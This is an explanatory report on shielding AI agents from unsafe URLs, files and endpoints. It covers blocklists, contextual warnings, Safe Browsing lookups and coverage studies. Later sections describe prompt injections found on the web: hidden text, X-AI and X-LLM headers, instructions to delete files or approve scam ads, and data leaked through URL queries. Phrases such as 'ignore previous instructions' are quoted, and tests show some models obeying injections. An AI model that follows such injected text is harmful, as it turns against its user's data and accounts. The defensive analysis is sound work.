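# Blocklists and contextual warnings: protecting AI agents from unsafe URLs, files and endpoints

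## What blocklists, shared warnings and AI agents are

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can open web pages, download files, run commands and call online services, often many times in one task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that views pages, clicks and types inside the user's own browser, with access to the same data as the user. Some of the addresses such an agent opens are unsafe, and nobody checks each one beforehand.

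Organisations that track attacks share what they find, and this data can protect agents as blocklists or as contextual warnings. A blocklist is a list of destinations to refuse. Software checks each request against the list and stops any that match. A destination is anything a link or instruction can send an agent to, whether a URL, a file to download or a service endpoint. A contextual warning is a shared record of what somebody observed at a destination, when and under what conditions they observed it, and how certain they were. It also recommends a response. The person, organisation or agent that submits the observation is the reporter.

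### URLs, files and endpoints

A URL is the address of a resource on the web. An invented one will serve to show its parts:

`https://docs.example.com/install/linux?version=4#step-2`

*Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, 2005) divides such an address into scheme, authority, path, query and fragment. The scheme, `https`, is the protocol for the request. The authority, `docs.example.com`, identifies the host and can end with a colon and a port number. The path, `/install/linux`, identifies one resource on that host. The query, `version=4`, passes extra values to the server. The fragment, `step-2`, marks a place within the page, and the browser never sends it to the server (MDN, *What is a URL?*).

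The authority can mislead a hasty reader. Any text in it before an @ sign is a user name, so `https://docs.example.com@files.example.org/` leads to `files.example.org`, not to the documentation site. The query can leak data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a page that gets an agent to load an address with a private detail, such as the user's email address, in its query. The request itself puts the detail in the server's logs, where the attacker can read it even if the agent never mentions it in its reply.

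The part of a URL that a rule matches also determines how much the rule covers. A rule that matches a host applies to every page on it, while a rule that matches a path can apply to a single page. A filter in the domain name system (DNS), which translates host names into network addresses, receives only the host name, so it must block all of `docs.example.com` or none of it.

A file's name and address reveal little about its contents, since whoever controls the server can put a different file in the same place. Security software therefore identifies a file by its hash, a short string that an algorithm computes from the file's bytes. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang) specifies algorithms for this purpose. The usual one, SHA-256, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. Two copies of a file have the same hash wherever they came from, and even a small edit almost certainly produces a different one. This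 makes changes easy to detect, but it also lets an attacker evade a list of bad hashes by recompiling the code or altering the file trivially, as *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023) notes. So although a match is strong evidence that a file is the known bad one, the lack of a match is hardly any evidence that a file is safe.

An endpoint is the network address of a service that an agent calls, such as an API (an interface through which programs request data or actions) or a tool server, which gives an agent additional tools. It usually looks like any other URL. Calling an endpoint differs from reading a page because the agent sends a structured request, often with a key to the user's account, and the service returns data or carries out an action. The owner of an unsafe endpoint can keep whatever the agent sends and choose what the endpoint returns. Much of the security literature, including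 Paine, instead uses "endpoint" to mean a laptop or other device on a network.

### The agent's two decisions

When an agent finds a link, it first decides whether to open it. Once it has the content, the agent decides whether to quote it, run it, follow an instruction in it or ignore it. A check can happen at either point.

A check made before an agent opens anything can either advise the agent or block the request. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, built a small demonstration of the advisory kind, in which a model could look up a domain's reputation in a Cisco database. The agent answered "do not connect" for a known malicious domain and reported that it was uncertain about a domain with no reputation on record. A blocking check sits outside the model, in a web gateway or a filtering DNS server for example, and every request must pass it before leaving. Cisco Talos prefers the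 lookup, arguing that a gateway takes away the agent's chance to weigh conflicting information and learn to decide well. That is a real loss, but the main weakness of advice is that it gives no protection if the model skips the lookup or ignores the result. The demonstration consisted of a few friendly queries and did not test for this.

Some checks test whether a URL is already public, rather than whether it has a bad reputation, before an agent opens it. OpenAI runs one that compares the exact URL with an index of public addresses, which a crawler compiles without access to any user's conversations. The agent may load a URL automatically if it is in the index. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and lets them decide. OpenAI reasons that an address that was already public, independently of the conversation, is unlikely to contain that user's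 secrets. It also says that this does not make the page's content trustworthy. The check will not detect an attacker's changes to a page at a long-established address.

For the second decision, the check has to look at what the agent is about to do. The usual danger is prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or message that an agent takes as instructions although its user never gave them. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a safeguard for when an agent has already accepted such text. If the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, the software either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. For a downloaded file, the check comes between saving and running it, when software can compute the file's hash and compare it with a known value.

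The two decisions often form a chain. If a page tells the agent to download a file, the agent must decide whether to open a new destination. A gate then has another chance to intervene, but it can do so only if it has a basis for flagging the file's address.

### Lists, indicators and sightings

IEEE's *Blocklists* describes entries such as IP addresses (the numerical addresses of machines), domain names, URLs and file hashes. A system that finds a match drops, rejects or quarantines the request, and everything absent from the list goes through. An allowlist reverses this default by listing the only destinations the agent may open. This works well for an agent that uses two or three fixed services, but poorly for one that has to search the open web. OpenAI also observes that many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can begin on a permitted domain and end on an attacker's.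 It adds that frequent false alarms train people to click through warnings without thinking.

IEEE lists three competing demands on blocklists: to catch everything harmful, to spare legitimate traffic and to keep up with attackers who change addresses. An operator who adds hosts to the list more readily will catch more attacks but also cause more false blocks, which are refusals of destinations that were safe for the task.

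Blocklists are built from indicators, which are observable values that people take as signs of an attack. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), from the US standards institute, defines indicators cautiously, as signs that "suggest" an attack is near or under way, or that a compromise may already have happened. An example from Paine shows why this caution is warranted. A connection to a server known to control a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, may point to a problem but does not prove one, particularly if the server is itself a victim and still does legitimate work for its owner.

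Indicators also differ in how long they remain useful. Paine ranks them by how hard they are for an attacker to change. File hashes rank lowest, and they are the most precise and become obsolete fastest. IP addresses and domain names are somewhat harder to replace, and the attacker's tools and methods are hardest of all. Blocklists use the lower levels because software can match a hash or a domain name exactly. An attacker's methods have to be described, which a warning can do. Paine writes that an indicator without context "is not much use for network defence". Context, such as the indicator's role in an attack and when it was last seen in use, lets a defender choose whether to log, monitor or block it.

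A feed is a stream of indicators or warnings that others subscribe to. Many feeds use STIX, a standard format that the standards body OASIS publishes for threat data. OASIS's worked example *Sighting of an Indicator* follows two imaginary companies. Alpha finds a malicious URL on its network and publishes it as an indicator. Beta subscribes, watches its own traffic for the URL and sees it once. It then publishes a sighting, which is a dated record of a further observation of an existing indicator. Beta's sighting includes the time and a count of one.

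Beta's record confirms only that the URL is in circulation. Beta was searching for a string that Alpha had supplied, so the record would look the same if Alpha had been wrong about the danger. Alpha's own entry describes the URL only as "potentially associated with malicious activity" and listed on several blocklists, with nothing about what happens to a visitor. STIX has fields for much more detail, but the reporter has to supply it.

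### From collection to use

The purpose of threat sharing is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase that Johnson and colleagues credit to Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) reviews 123 papers on the subject and divides the work into three stages: collection, production and use.

They illustrate the stages with the example of an employee who opens a PDF that downloads malware. Collection happens inside the victim's organisation, where one sensor identifies the malicious PDF, another flags traffic to the attacker's server and a third logs the malware as it scans the internal network. These records contain internal addresses and machine names, so the organisation cannot share them unedited. In production, analysts extract the attacker's indicators, describe the behaviour in standard terms,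 remove whatever identifies the victim and convert the report into a format that others can read. Use begins when a second organisation receives the report. It checks that the report is authentic and relevant, assesses whether its existing defences would stop the attack, and searches its own network for signs of it.

Researchers have studied the middle stage far less than the other two. Of the 123 papers, 16 address it, 44 address collection and 71 address use, with a few papers counted twice. Practitioners told Vasan and colleagues that they still do most of this work by hand. Manual work suits agents poorly, because they may need to learn that a page has been altered within hours of the change.

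### An altered documentation page

Suppose that `docs.example.com` hosts the manual for a popular software library. (IANA reserves example.com and example.org for use in documentation.) The host is reputable and its pages are sound, except that an attacker has altered the instructions on the Linux installation page. The instructions are now to download `https://files.example.org/setup.sh` and then register the installation at `https://api.example.org/v1/register`. Both the file and the endpoint are unsafe.

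An agent working for another organisation noticed the change two hours ago. It had a copy of the page from the previous day that contained neither instruction. It downloaded the file and found that its hash differed from the one that the library's maintainers publish, and it stopped there. What it learned could reach other agents in either of these forms:

| Blocklist entry | Contextual warning |
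|---|---|
| `docs.example.com/install/linux` | At 09:40 UTC on 5 October 2026 an agent opened this page once, without logging in. The page told it to download `setup.sh` from `files.example.org` and to register at `api.example.org`. The previous day's copy contained neither instruction. The file's hash did not match the maintainers' published hash. The agent did not run the file or call the endpoint. Four other pages on the host looked normal. Confidence is high that the page has changed, moderate that the file is harmful and low as regards the endpoint. Recommended response: read the page if the task requires it, but do not run the file or call the endpoint. |

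The blocklist entry supports only one response, refusing the page. A gate can apply it instantly, and no wording on the page can override the block. But the entry doesn't block a forum post that links to the same file, and if the list's operator enters the whole host instead, every agent using the list loses access to a manual that is almost entirely sound. The page also may not be on any list two hours after the discovery.

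The warning supports a narrower response and shows which of its claims rest on little evidence. But it comes from a reporter the recipient may have no reason to trust, it describes a single visit, and the maintainers may already have repaired the page. The warning also cannot stop a request, so an agent that reads it may still run the file.

A second agent's user has asked it to install the library, and at 11:40 the agent is about to open the page. Its operator must decide what to tell the agent about the page, the file and the endpoint, and which actions to block regardless of what the agent concludes.

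## How blocklists work and how much they catch

The easiest precaution for the second agent's operator is to check the page, file and endpoint against a blocklist. Whether this helps depends on how the software matches an address to an entry and whether anyone has listed that address yet.

### Looking up a URL

Google Safe Browsing supplies the list of unsafe sites that Chrome, Safari and Firefox use. A lookup first converts the URL to a standard form. Without this step, an attacker could make a listed URL look new by doubling a slash, putting capitals in the host name or replacing letters with percent codes. The rules in Google's *URLs and Hashing* require deleting the fragment, decoding percent codes until none are left, changing the host name to lower case and collapsing repeated slashes into one. They also require converting a numerical address in octal or hexadecimal to the usual four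 decimal numbers.

The software then combines parts of the host with parts of the path to make a set of shorter addresses, which Google calls expressions. It leaves out the scheme, user name, password and port. The earlier example, `https://docs.example.com/install/linux?version=4#step-2`, gives eight expressions:

```
docs.example.com/install/linux?version=4
docs.example.com/install/linux
docs.example.com/install/
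docs.example.com/
example.com/install/linux?version=4
example.com/install/linux
example.com/install/
example.com/
```

A longer URL can give up to 30 combinations, from five forms of the host and six of the path. If any of them is on the list, the URL counts as unsafe. An entry for `docs.example.com/install/linux` therefore covers that page whatever its query. Because the software drops the port, no entry can separate two services that differ only in port number. This rarely affects people reading web pages, but it might affect an agent that calls endpoints.

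Next, the software computes the SHA-256 hash of each expression and takes the first 4 of its 32 bytes. In Local List Mode, an older method that Google still offers, the device stores the list as prefixes of this kind. If nothing matches, the lookup ends without a network request. A match needs confirmation because four bytes have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so unrelated addresses can share a prefix. The software sends the matching prefix to Google's server, which returns every full hash on its list that begins with that prefix. The URL counts as unsafe only if one of these matches a full hash computed on the device. Sending only the prefix also protects privacy, because many URLs share it and the server cannot determine which one the user was about to open.

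### What real-time checking changed

A device's copy of the list lacks any site added since the copy was last updated. Chrome used to update its copy every 30 to 60 minutes, although most unsafe sites existed for less than ten minutes, according to Google (2024). In March 2024, Chrome's standard mode began checking sites against the list on Google's server, which can include a site as soon as Google discovers it.

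Version 5 of the Safe Browsing protocol makes the same kind of check available to other software. Google's *Overview* describes this as a move from allowing by default to checking by default. The device downloads a second list, the Global Cache, of sites that are probably harmless. According to Google's *Real Time Mode*, the software first looks for the URL's hashes in the Global Cache. If it finds one, it checks only the device's own copy of the threat list. If it finds none, it checks the recent server answers it has saved, then sends the server any hash prefixes they don't cover.

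Skipping the server avoids many requests, but it could weaken protection against the altered manual. A match on any of a URL's expressions is enough to skip the server, so if the Global Cache contains `docs.example.com/`, every page on that host is checked only against the local list. Even if Google listed the altered page immediately, the second agent would be unprotected until its local list next updated.

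The result of a lookup can also mislead an agent. The procedure returns UNSAFE for a match, UNSURE when the local list has to decide, and SAFE for everything else. SAFE means only that Google has not listed the address. A model that receives only that word may trust a page that nobody has examined, so "not listed" would be a better message. The procedure also returns UNSURE after a network error, so during an outage the local list replaces the real-time check.

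In 2024 Google was also introducing an asynchronous check, which lets a page load while the check is still running. A person needs a few seconds to read a page and type a password, but an agent could read the page and act on it before the check finishes.

An agent can use Safe Browsing by sending the server each whole URL instead of a hash prefix. This is simpler to build, but an agent's URLs can contain private data, which would then go to Google. Google's *How To Guides* also describes a mode that stores nothing on the device and checks every URL with the server. That would suit an agent on a temporary machine, though each page requires a network request. Google restricts the Safe Browsing interface to non-commercial use and directs commercial users to the Web Risk API.

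### Blocking by host name and by file hash

A protective DNS service applies a list earlier, when a device looks up a host's network address. If the host name is on the list, the service gives a wrong answer or refuses to answer, so the device does not reach the host (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025, *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*). A single filter can cover every program on a network, including command-line tools that don't use a browser's list. It does not block links that contain a numerical address, because the device has no name to look up.

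A blocked answer can look like an ordinary network fault, so an agent might search for the same file elsewhere. Plonka and colleagues cite a May 2025 report in which ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, recommends that operators use DNS error codes to make blocking visible. An agent's software could read such a code and stop the agent from retrying.

To check a file, the software computes the hash of the whole download and looks it up in a list of hashes of known bad files. A trivial edit defeats such a list, as Paine warns, because SHA-256 spreads any change in the input across the entire output. The words `hello` and `Hello` differ by a single bit, yet their hashes begin `2cf24dba` and `185f8db3`. A server can edit the file slightly for every download, so that no two victims receive files with the same hash.

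Similarity hashing is one answer to this, since it gives similar files similar values. *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026) proposes a private form of similarity blocklisting that is also meant to resist attackers who swap a file between the check and its use. Any such scheme needs a similarity threshold, and a loose one will block harmless files that share code with malicious ones. Exact hashes work better in an allowlist. When the first agent compared the hash of `setup.sh` with the one the maintainers had published, even a one-byte change would have caused a mismatch.

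### The case for blocklists

The strongest argument for a blocklist is that it does not rely on the model's judgement. A gate can compare hashes before the model reads any of the page, so a prompt injection there cannot influence the result. The same address also produces the same result until the list changes, which no one can promise of a model reading a hostile page. An operator can therefore test the gate with a known bad URL and be confident that it will block that URL again.

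Lookups are also fast, and a local one takes only a handful of hash computations. Google says Safe Browsing protects more than 5 billion devices. Investigating a site takes far longer, even with a system designed for speed. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) presents a scam detector in which two small models explore a website, check its claims against outside sources and write a report. It takes a median of 43.8 seconds per site, so an agent that investigated fifty pages this way would need more than half an hour. Once an investigator has listed a bad site, everyone who uses the list benefits without repeating the work.

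The large browser blocklists also seem to cause few false blocks, which matters because a false block can stop an agent from completing its task. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) describes them as highly accurate, with few false positives. *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020) explains that operators verify that a site is malicious before they list it, to avoid disrupting legitimate websites. This verification delays listing, and it can fail if an attacker shows the operator's crawler a harmless page.

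Free DNS lists deserve less confidence. Plonka and colleagues found that users often can't easily find out why a domain is on a list. In one case, a curator persistently blocked a popular domain that another deliberately left unblocked.

### Coverage and listing delay

Coverage is the share of unsafe destinations that a list contains at a given moment. Listing delay is the time between a destination becoming unsafe and appearing on the list. Nobody has a complete register of unsafe destinations, so researchers must measure both on a sample, and their choice of sample has a large effect on the result.

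Kaur and colleagues looked for new sites by running their detector from 1 to 28 October 2026 on Certstream, a public stream of domains with newly issued web certificates. Of 21.7 million domains, 552,809 had a website they could open. The detector flagged 4,054 of these, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 4,042 were scams. They immediately reported every site to the four protection services in the table and revisited it for seven days to see when a warning appeared.

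| Protection | All scams, at discovery | All scams, seven days after reporting | Credential phishing, at discovery | Other scams, at discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 33.0% | 44.1% | 7.9% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% | 41.6% | 7.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% | 36.8% | 9.7% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% | 49.9% | 11.2% |
| At least one of the four | 27.5% | – | 61.2% | 17.4% |

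All four together missed 72.5% of the sites at discovery. Even after a week, the best of them covered less than half.

The gap between the last two columns matters more for agents. Credential phishing, where a site tries to collect login details, made up 934 of the 4,042 sites. The rest included fake shops, fraudulent investments and invented jobs. Kaur and colleagues note that most automated defences focus on credential phishing. The other scams are also hard to recognise from a single page. In a separate test, human coders had up to two minutes to examine each of 60 scam sites and correctly identified only 37.

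An agent that shops for its user would be exposed to this weakness. Safe Browsing flagged 12.5% of online-purchase scams at discovery and 26.7% within the week, compared with 44.1% and 69.8% of sites impersonating banks and card companies. Among sites that received a warning, the median time until it appeared was 96 hours for the purchase scams and 30 hours for the impersonation sites.

The study's design biases these figures in both directions. Kaur and colleagues tested the sites when they were very new, and some may not yet have had any visitors, which makes coverage at discovery look worse than the protection people actually get. By the end of the week, 41.3% of the sites were offline and no longer needed a blocklist entry.

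On the other hand, the researchers reported every site themselves, so the seven-day column shows how the services performed when sites were reported promptly. The services confirmed that these reports helped them detect 412 sites. The test also used Chrome's Enhanced protection, which can detect sites that Google has not yet listed. An agent that queries only the list would lack this extra detection and might do worse.

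The sample also contains only scams that the detector recognised. When the researchers checked 2,000 of the sites it had classified as harmless, they found one scam. At that rate, the detector would have missed about 270 scams, though one case is weak evidence for that estimate. The study also drew its sites from new certificates, which over-represent new domains relative to hacked pages on established hosts, so it has little bearing on the altered manual.

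A different sample can make coverage look much higher. *PhishLumos* (2025) starts from a single phishing URL and searches for the rest of the campaign. It found 77,391 URLs that were missing from the original data, and at least one of 90 security engines later flagged 80.5% of them. The researchers had deliberately looked for relatives of known attacks, given the engines time to catch up, and counted a URL as confirmed if even one engine flagged it. An operator could catch more by pooling lists in the same way, but would then also block any safe URL that a single engine wrongly flagged.

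Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) studied listing delay on a larger scale in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*. They used data from July 2021 to October 2024 on 690,502 phishing domains from seven blocklists, the largest of which was run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. Where they could find a registration date, they measured the time from registration to detection. The median was 42.4 days overall, 16.3 days for domains that attackers had registered for phishing, and 86 days for legitimate domains that attackers had compromised. The median was 1.4 days for domains imitating the US Postal Service and 440 days for those imitating Microsoft.

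This study cannot show what share of malicious sites blocklists catch, because its sample contains only domains that came from a blocklist. The delays also overstate how long a site was dangerous but unlisted, because they are counted from registration, which may be months before an attack begins. For a compromised domain, they are counted from when its legitimate owner registered it. The comparison between compromised and maliciously registered domains is also shaky. Lim and colleagues classed a domain as compromised if it showed none of four signs of malicious registration, such as a brand name or random-looking letters in the domain, so that group probably also includes attackers' own domains with ordinary names.

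The study also found that PhishStats, Malware-filter, OpenPhish and PhishTank detected domains a median of 2.3 to 4.4 days after APWG, so an operator who relies on one of them may be protected several days late. Phishunt's median lag was 931 days, but much of this could be an artefact, because the researchers collected APWG's entries from July 2021 and the other lists' entries only from May 2024. A domain that Phishunt had listed in 2022 and still listed in 2024 would seem to have been added years late.

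Plonka and colleagues sampled real traffic instead. For a week in June 2025 they captured more than 890 million DNS response packets on a network serving hundreds of research and education institutions. They compared the 1.79 million distinct names in those packets with three free threat lists. A phishing list from the Open Threat Exchange matched 27 names, HaGeZi's Threat Intelligence Feed matched 2,907, and a malware list from Université Toulouse Capitole matched 236. No name was on all three lists, and only 30 were on two.

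Using real traffic avoids the bias of sampling from the lists themselves, but nobody knows how many of the 1.79 million names were unsafe, so the match counts don't show how many threats the lists missed or how many matches were mistakes. The matches do show that the lists are poor substitutes for one another. HaGeZi's feed matched about a hundred times as many names as the Open Threat Exchange list, but it contained only three of the 27 names that the Open Threat Exchange list matched.

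Earlier researchers avoided the sampling problem by building their own test sites. Over nine months, Oest and colleagues launched 2,862 harmless imitations of PayPal pages and reported them to three browser blocklists. The simplest pages appeared on the lists in as little as 55 minutes on average. Common evasion techniques, such as a redirect through a link shortener, raised the average to as much as 2 hours and 58 minutes, and some JavaScript tricks kept pages off the lists altogether. Because the researchers reported their own pages, these times don't include how long it takes someone to discover a real phishing site.

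Pourmohamad and colleagues ran similar experiments on Chrome before real-time checking became standard. In April 2023, 10% of their uncloaked test pages were on the blocklist within an hour and 51% after seven days. Most cloaked pages, which hid their content from crawlers, stayed unblocked. Chrome also runs a detector in the browser that sends suspicious pages to Google as candidates for the blocklist. The detector consistently failed to block phishing pages without a login form. Kaur and colleagues later measured a similar weakness in four products.

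### How many visits a list stops

Coverage does not by itself tell an operator how much protection a list gives, because a site can do its damage before it is listed. The share of visits to unsafe sites that a list stops is:

**visits stopped = coverage × share of visits made after listing**

Coverage here means the share of sites that are eventually listed. Suppose coverage is 60%, and 40% of visits to the listed sites happen before listing. The list stops the other 60% of those visits, which is 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% of all visits. Of the 64% that get through, 40 percentage points go to sites that are never listed and 24 to sites that had not yet been listed.

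The calculation assumes that listed and unlisted sites are equally busy, but listed sites may be busier because more visitors means more chances for someone to report them. If the listed 60% of sites received 90% of the visits, the list would stop 0.90 × 0.60, or 54%, of visits. Counting sites can therefore underestimate how much a list stops if it catches the busy sites and misses the less busy ones.

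Most human visits to phishing pages seem to happen before the pages are listed. Pourmohamad and colleagues cite earlier research in which 75% of victims reached phishing pages before blocking began. At that rate, a list with 60% coverage would stop only 15% of visits.

*Sunrise to Sunset*, a 2020 study of 4.8 million phishing victims, found that the average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings peaked seven hours later, according to the extract in MalwareTips' *phishing campaigns from first to last victim take 21h on average*. The attack then continued for about five more hours.

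Those victims were people, and many had followed links in messages. No one seems to have published measurements of when agents visit unsafe sites. Agents could well visit earlier than people do, because an agent that handles a mailbox can open a link seconds after it arrives, at any hour, and thousands of copies of the agent can do so at the same time. If 80% of visits came before listing, a list with 60% coverage would stop 12% of all visits.

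But agents also find pages through search results, old documentation and links in software, and these visits might be spread over months. If only 10% of them came before listing, the same list would stop 54%. This share probably differs between kinds of agents, so an operator would get a better estimate by comparing the agent's own browsing logs with the dates sites were listed than by using a figure from research on people.

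Agents could also lengthen the listing delay. Blocklist operators learn about sites partly from user reports and from browsers that detect suspicious pages. If only agents visit a page and their software sends no reports, operators lose both sources. Software that reported what agents found could make up for this and might be faster than waiting for user reports.

The second agent is due to open the altered page at 11:40, two hours after the first agent noticed the change. Oest and colleagues tested blocklists with imitation login pages, which they reported immediately. Two hours was long enough for blocklists to add the simplest pages, but not some of the evasive ones. The altered page has no login form and is on a reputable host, so it will probably not be on a list by 11:40 even if the first agent's operator reported it at once.

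## Dangers to agents that a list entry misses

Faster listing would protect the second agent from the altered installation page. It would do much less for an agent that leaks a secret through a web address or reads a page whose text is dangerous only to language models. A blocklist entry records only that an address is unsafe, and in the cases below an agent or its operator would need to know more.

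### One bad page on a good host

Many hosts publish content from more than one author. A forum shows its members' comments, a job board shows employers' advertisements, and a hosting company gives each customer a subdomain or a folder. An attacker who can post on such a host benefits from its good reputation, as does an intruder who breaks into a company's own site and changes one page, as in the example of `docs.example.com`. Adding the whole host to a blocklist also blocks everyone else's pages, while leaving it off lets the bad page through.

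Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give an idea of how poor this trade can be. They searched about half of the October 2025 archive from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, for prompt injections. Most were in site operators' own content, but 2,124 were in material that other people had submitted to a platform, such as job postings, on 2,058 pages across only 25 hosts. Another 220 were in comments and similar posts, on 127 pages across 81 hosts. Listing all 81 hosts would block 81 whole websites to stop 127 pages.

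Hosting services that give customers their own subdomains are easier to handle. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article from the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, Unit 42, includes two injections on subdomains of the shared platform `pages.dev`. One is a script that instructs an agent to subscribe its user to a paid plan. A list can block that subdomain without blocking the platform's other customers, but a new subdomain costs an attacker very little.

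An attacker could also alter a file that people seldom open, such as `llms.txt`, a text file in which a website describes itself to language models and links to its important pages. Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files, a few of which contain prompt injections. Webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) reports that 110 of 736 hosting and infrastructure companies publish one, and that none of the 110 has a control that would detect a change to it. The lack of controls is hard to establish from outside, because file monitoring usually leaves no public trace. But if an edit did go unnoticed, agents would receive it under the company's own name, and no list operator would want to block a hosting company's entire site because of it.

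To detect a harmful page on a reputable host, a defender needs the page's exact path and an earlier copy to compare it with. Knowing who wrote the text also helps, because an instruction to run a program is more suspicious in a comment from a member who joined that morning than in a library's own manual.

### Redirects that end somewhere else

A server redirects a visitor by replying with a new address, which the browser then requests automatically. Websites do this when a page moves, when a user logs in or when they want to count clicks. Some sites take the new address from the link itself, as in this invented example:

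`https://www.example.com/out?to=https://files.example.org/setup.sh`

A link can start at a reputable site but deliver a file from an attacker's host. OpenAI warns that a check of only the first domain would approve such a link.

Whether a blocklist also misses a redirect's destination depends on where the check runs. Each step of a redirect is a separate request, so a gate that all traffic must pass through can check every one. If the agent's software instead looks up the URL once and hands it to a browsing tool that follows redirects by itself, a lookup of `www.example.com` doesn't cover the addresses it redirects to. Encryption limits a network gate too, because it hides the path of a web request. Unless the gate decrypts the traffic, it can match the final host but not a particular page there.

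Listing the redirecting site is a poor substitute for checking the final address. An entry for the full link fails as soon as the attacker changes the query, and an entry for `www.example.com/out` blocks every outgoing link the site redirects this way.

A redirect can also send different visitors to different pages. In its research on invented domains, Unit 42 notes that attackers can use redirects to show harmless content to automated crawlers and something else to people. A list operator's crawler may follow the same link as an agent but reach a different page. Exposing the danger would require knowing the full sequence of addresses and the kind of visitor that received it.

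### Pages that are dangerous only to agents

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as one body of input, with no reliable barrier between them. An attacker can hide the injected text from visitors, for example in white letters on a white background or in an HTML comment, so a person who opens the page has no reason to report it. The page may also have no login form or malicious download, so software that looks for phishing or malware has little to detect.

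In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for such pages. It first searched Common Crawl's monthly archives, which contain 2 to 3 billion pages each, for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". It then used its Gemini model to classify each match as related to the page's subject or out of place, and people reviewed the results. The classification was necessary because most of the raw matches were harmless, often in research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. A filter that blocked every page containing these phrases would block much of the literature on the subject.

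Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an instruction to adopt a different tone. Others were instructions for AI assistants to promote a business, add context to a summary or stay away. One was designed to lure agents to a page that streams text forever. Google also found a small number designed to steal data and several that would delete the user's files, but considered them unsophisticated. Its count of malicious injections rose by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 archives. Google gave no totals with this figure, so the rise could be from a very small number.

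Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. After grouping and reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. About eight in every million pages therefore had a confirmed injection. An agent that opened 20,000 pages a day at random would come across such a page roughly every six days.

Agents do not browse at random, though. The researchers found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and the greatest concentration among those ranked between 100,000 and one million. Job listing, web hosting and shopping sites had higher rates, even among some of the more popular sites.

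The researchers then searched for more examples with Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet by numerical address. This raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The larger collection is useful for studying what injections look like, but not for estimating how common they are, because the researchers added only pages that matched their phrases.

Of the 15,387 injections, 7,887 were in HTTP headers, lines of information that a server sends before the page and that a browser does not display. Nearly all of these used one of two non-standard header names, `X-AI` and `X-LLM`. Headers also contained at least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections in Common Crawl, or 45%, so the scanning services alone do not explain the result. The researchers checked header matches less thoroughly than the rest of the study's data, accepting every match as genuine because they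 thought such phrases were unlikely to appear in a standard header by accident.

An HTTP header can influence a model only if the agent's software passes it on. Trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* recommends leaving headers out of the model's input by default. This would keep about half of the prompt injections in its collection from reaching the model, without a blocklist.

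Few of the injections seem to be attempts to take over an agent for profit. The researchers labeled 8,469 as requests for garbage output, such as a long series of random numbers, 4,093 as attempts to restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 as attempts to reveal whether the visitor was an AI. Only 157 contained destructive commands, and 13 were attempts to extract secrets. Some injections had more than one label. The main targets were crawlers that copy websites' content. If a list operator listed every page with an injection, most entries would be for sites whose owners apparently object to scraping, and agents would lose access to pages that posed little danger to them.

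The more serious examples come from Unit 42, which used its own internet telemetry instead of a public crawl. In December 2025 it reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Other pages contained instructions to delete a database or crash the machine running the agent. Unit 42 identified 22 techniques for writing and concealing these instructions. It said it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad-checking agent in real use.

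Unit 42 sells protection against these attacks, and its article doesn't estimate how common they are across the web. According to Trackr.live, 85.2% of the jailbreak wording in Unit 42's data was social engineering, such as requests disguised as security updates or compliance tasks. The other two searches can miss injections that don't use wording like "ignore previous instructions", so the counts from Common Crawl are minimums.

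To test how often models obey injections, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different ones, presented the page containing each in four forms, and asked 13 models to summarise it. They reviewed all 5,200 results by hand.

| Form of the page given to the model | Model followed the injection | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
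| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed injections most often when pages were converted to plain text, probably because conversion removes the signs that a passage was invisible on the page. The low figure for raw responses may understate the risk, because about a quarter of those runs failed, mostly on pages too long for the model. Small models followed 8% of injections in plain text. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

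These tests are weak evidence of what an agent with tools would do. The models only had to write a summary, and most of the injections were generic messages addressed to any crawler. An attacker who had studied a particular agent could write more effective injections, while a commercial agent's safeguards could stop attempts that succeeded here.

Injections also last much longer than phishing sites. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time. Slow listing is therefore unlikely to explain why blocklists miss any of them, although Khodayari and colleagues did not test how many of their pages were on a list. The 65.8% figure also overrepresents long-lived injections, because it covers only pages that still had one in October 2025. When the researchers reopened pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in ordinary HTML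 elements were gone. An operator who had listed those pages in October and never rechecked them would have been blocking many clean pages by January.

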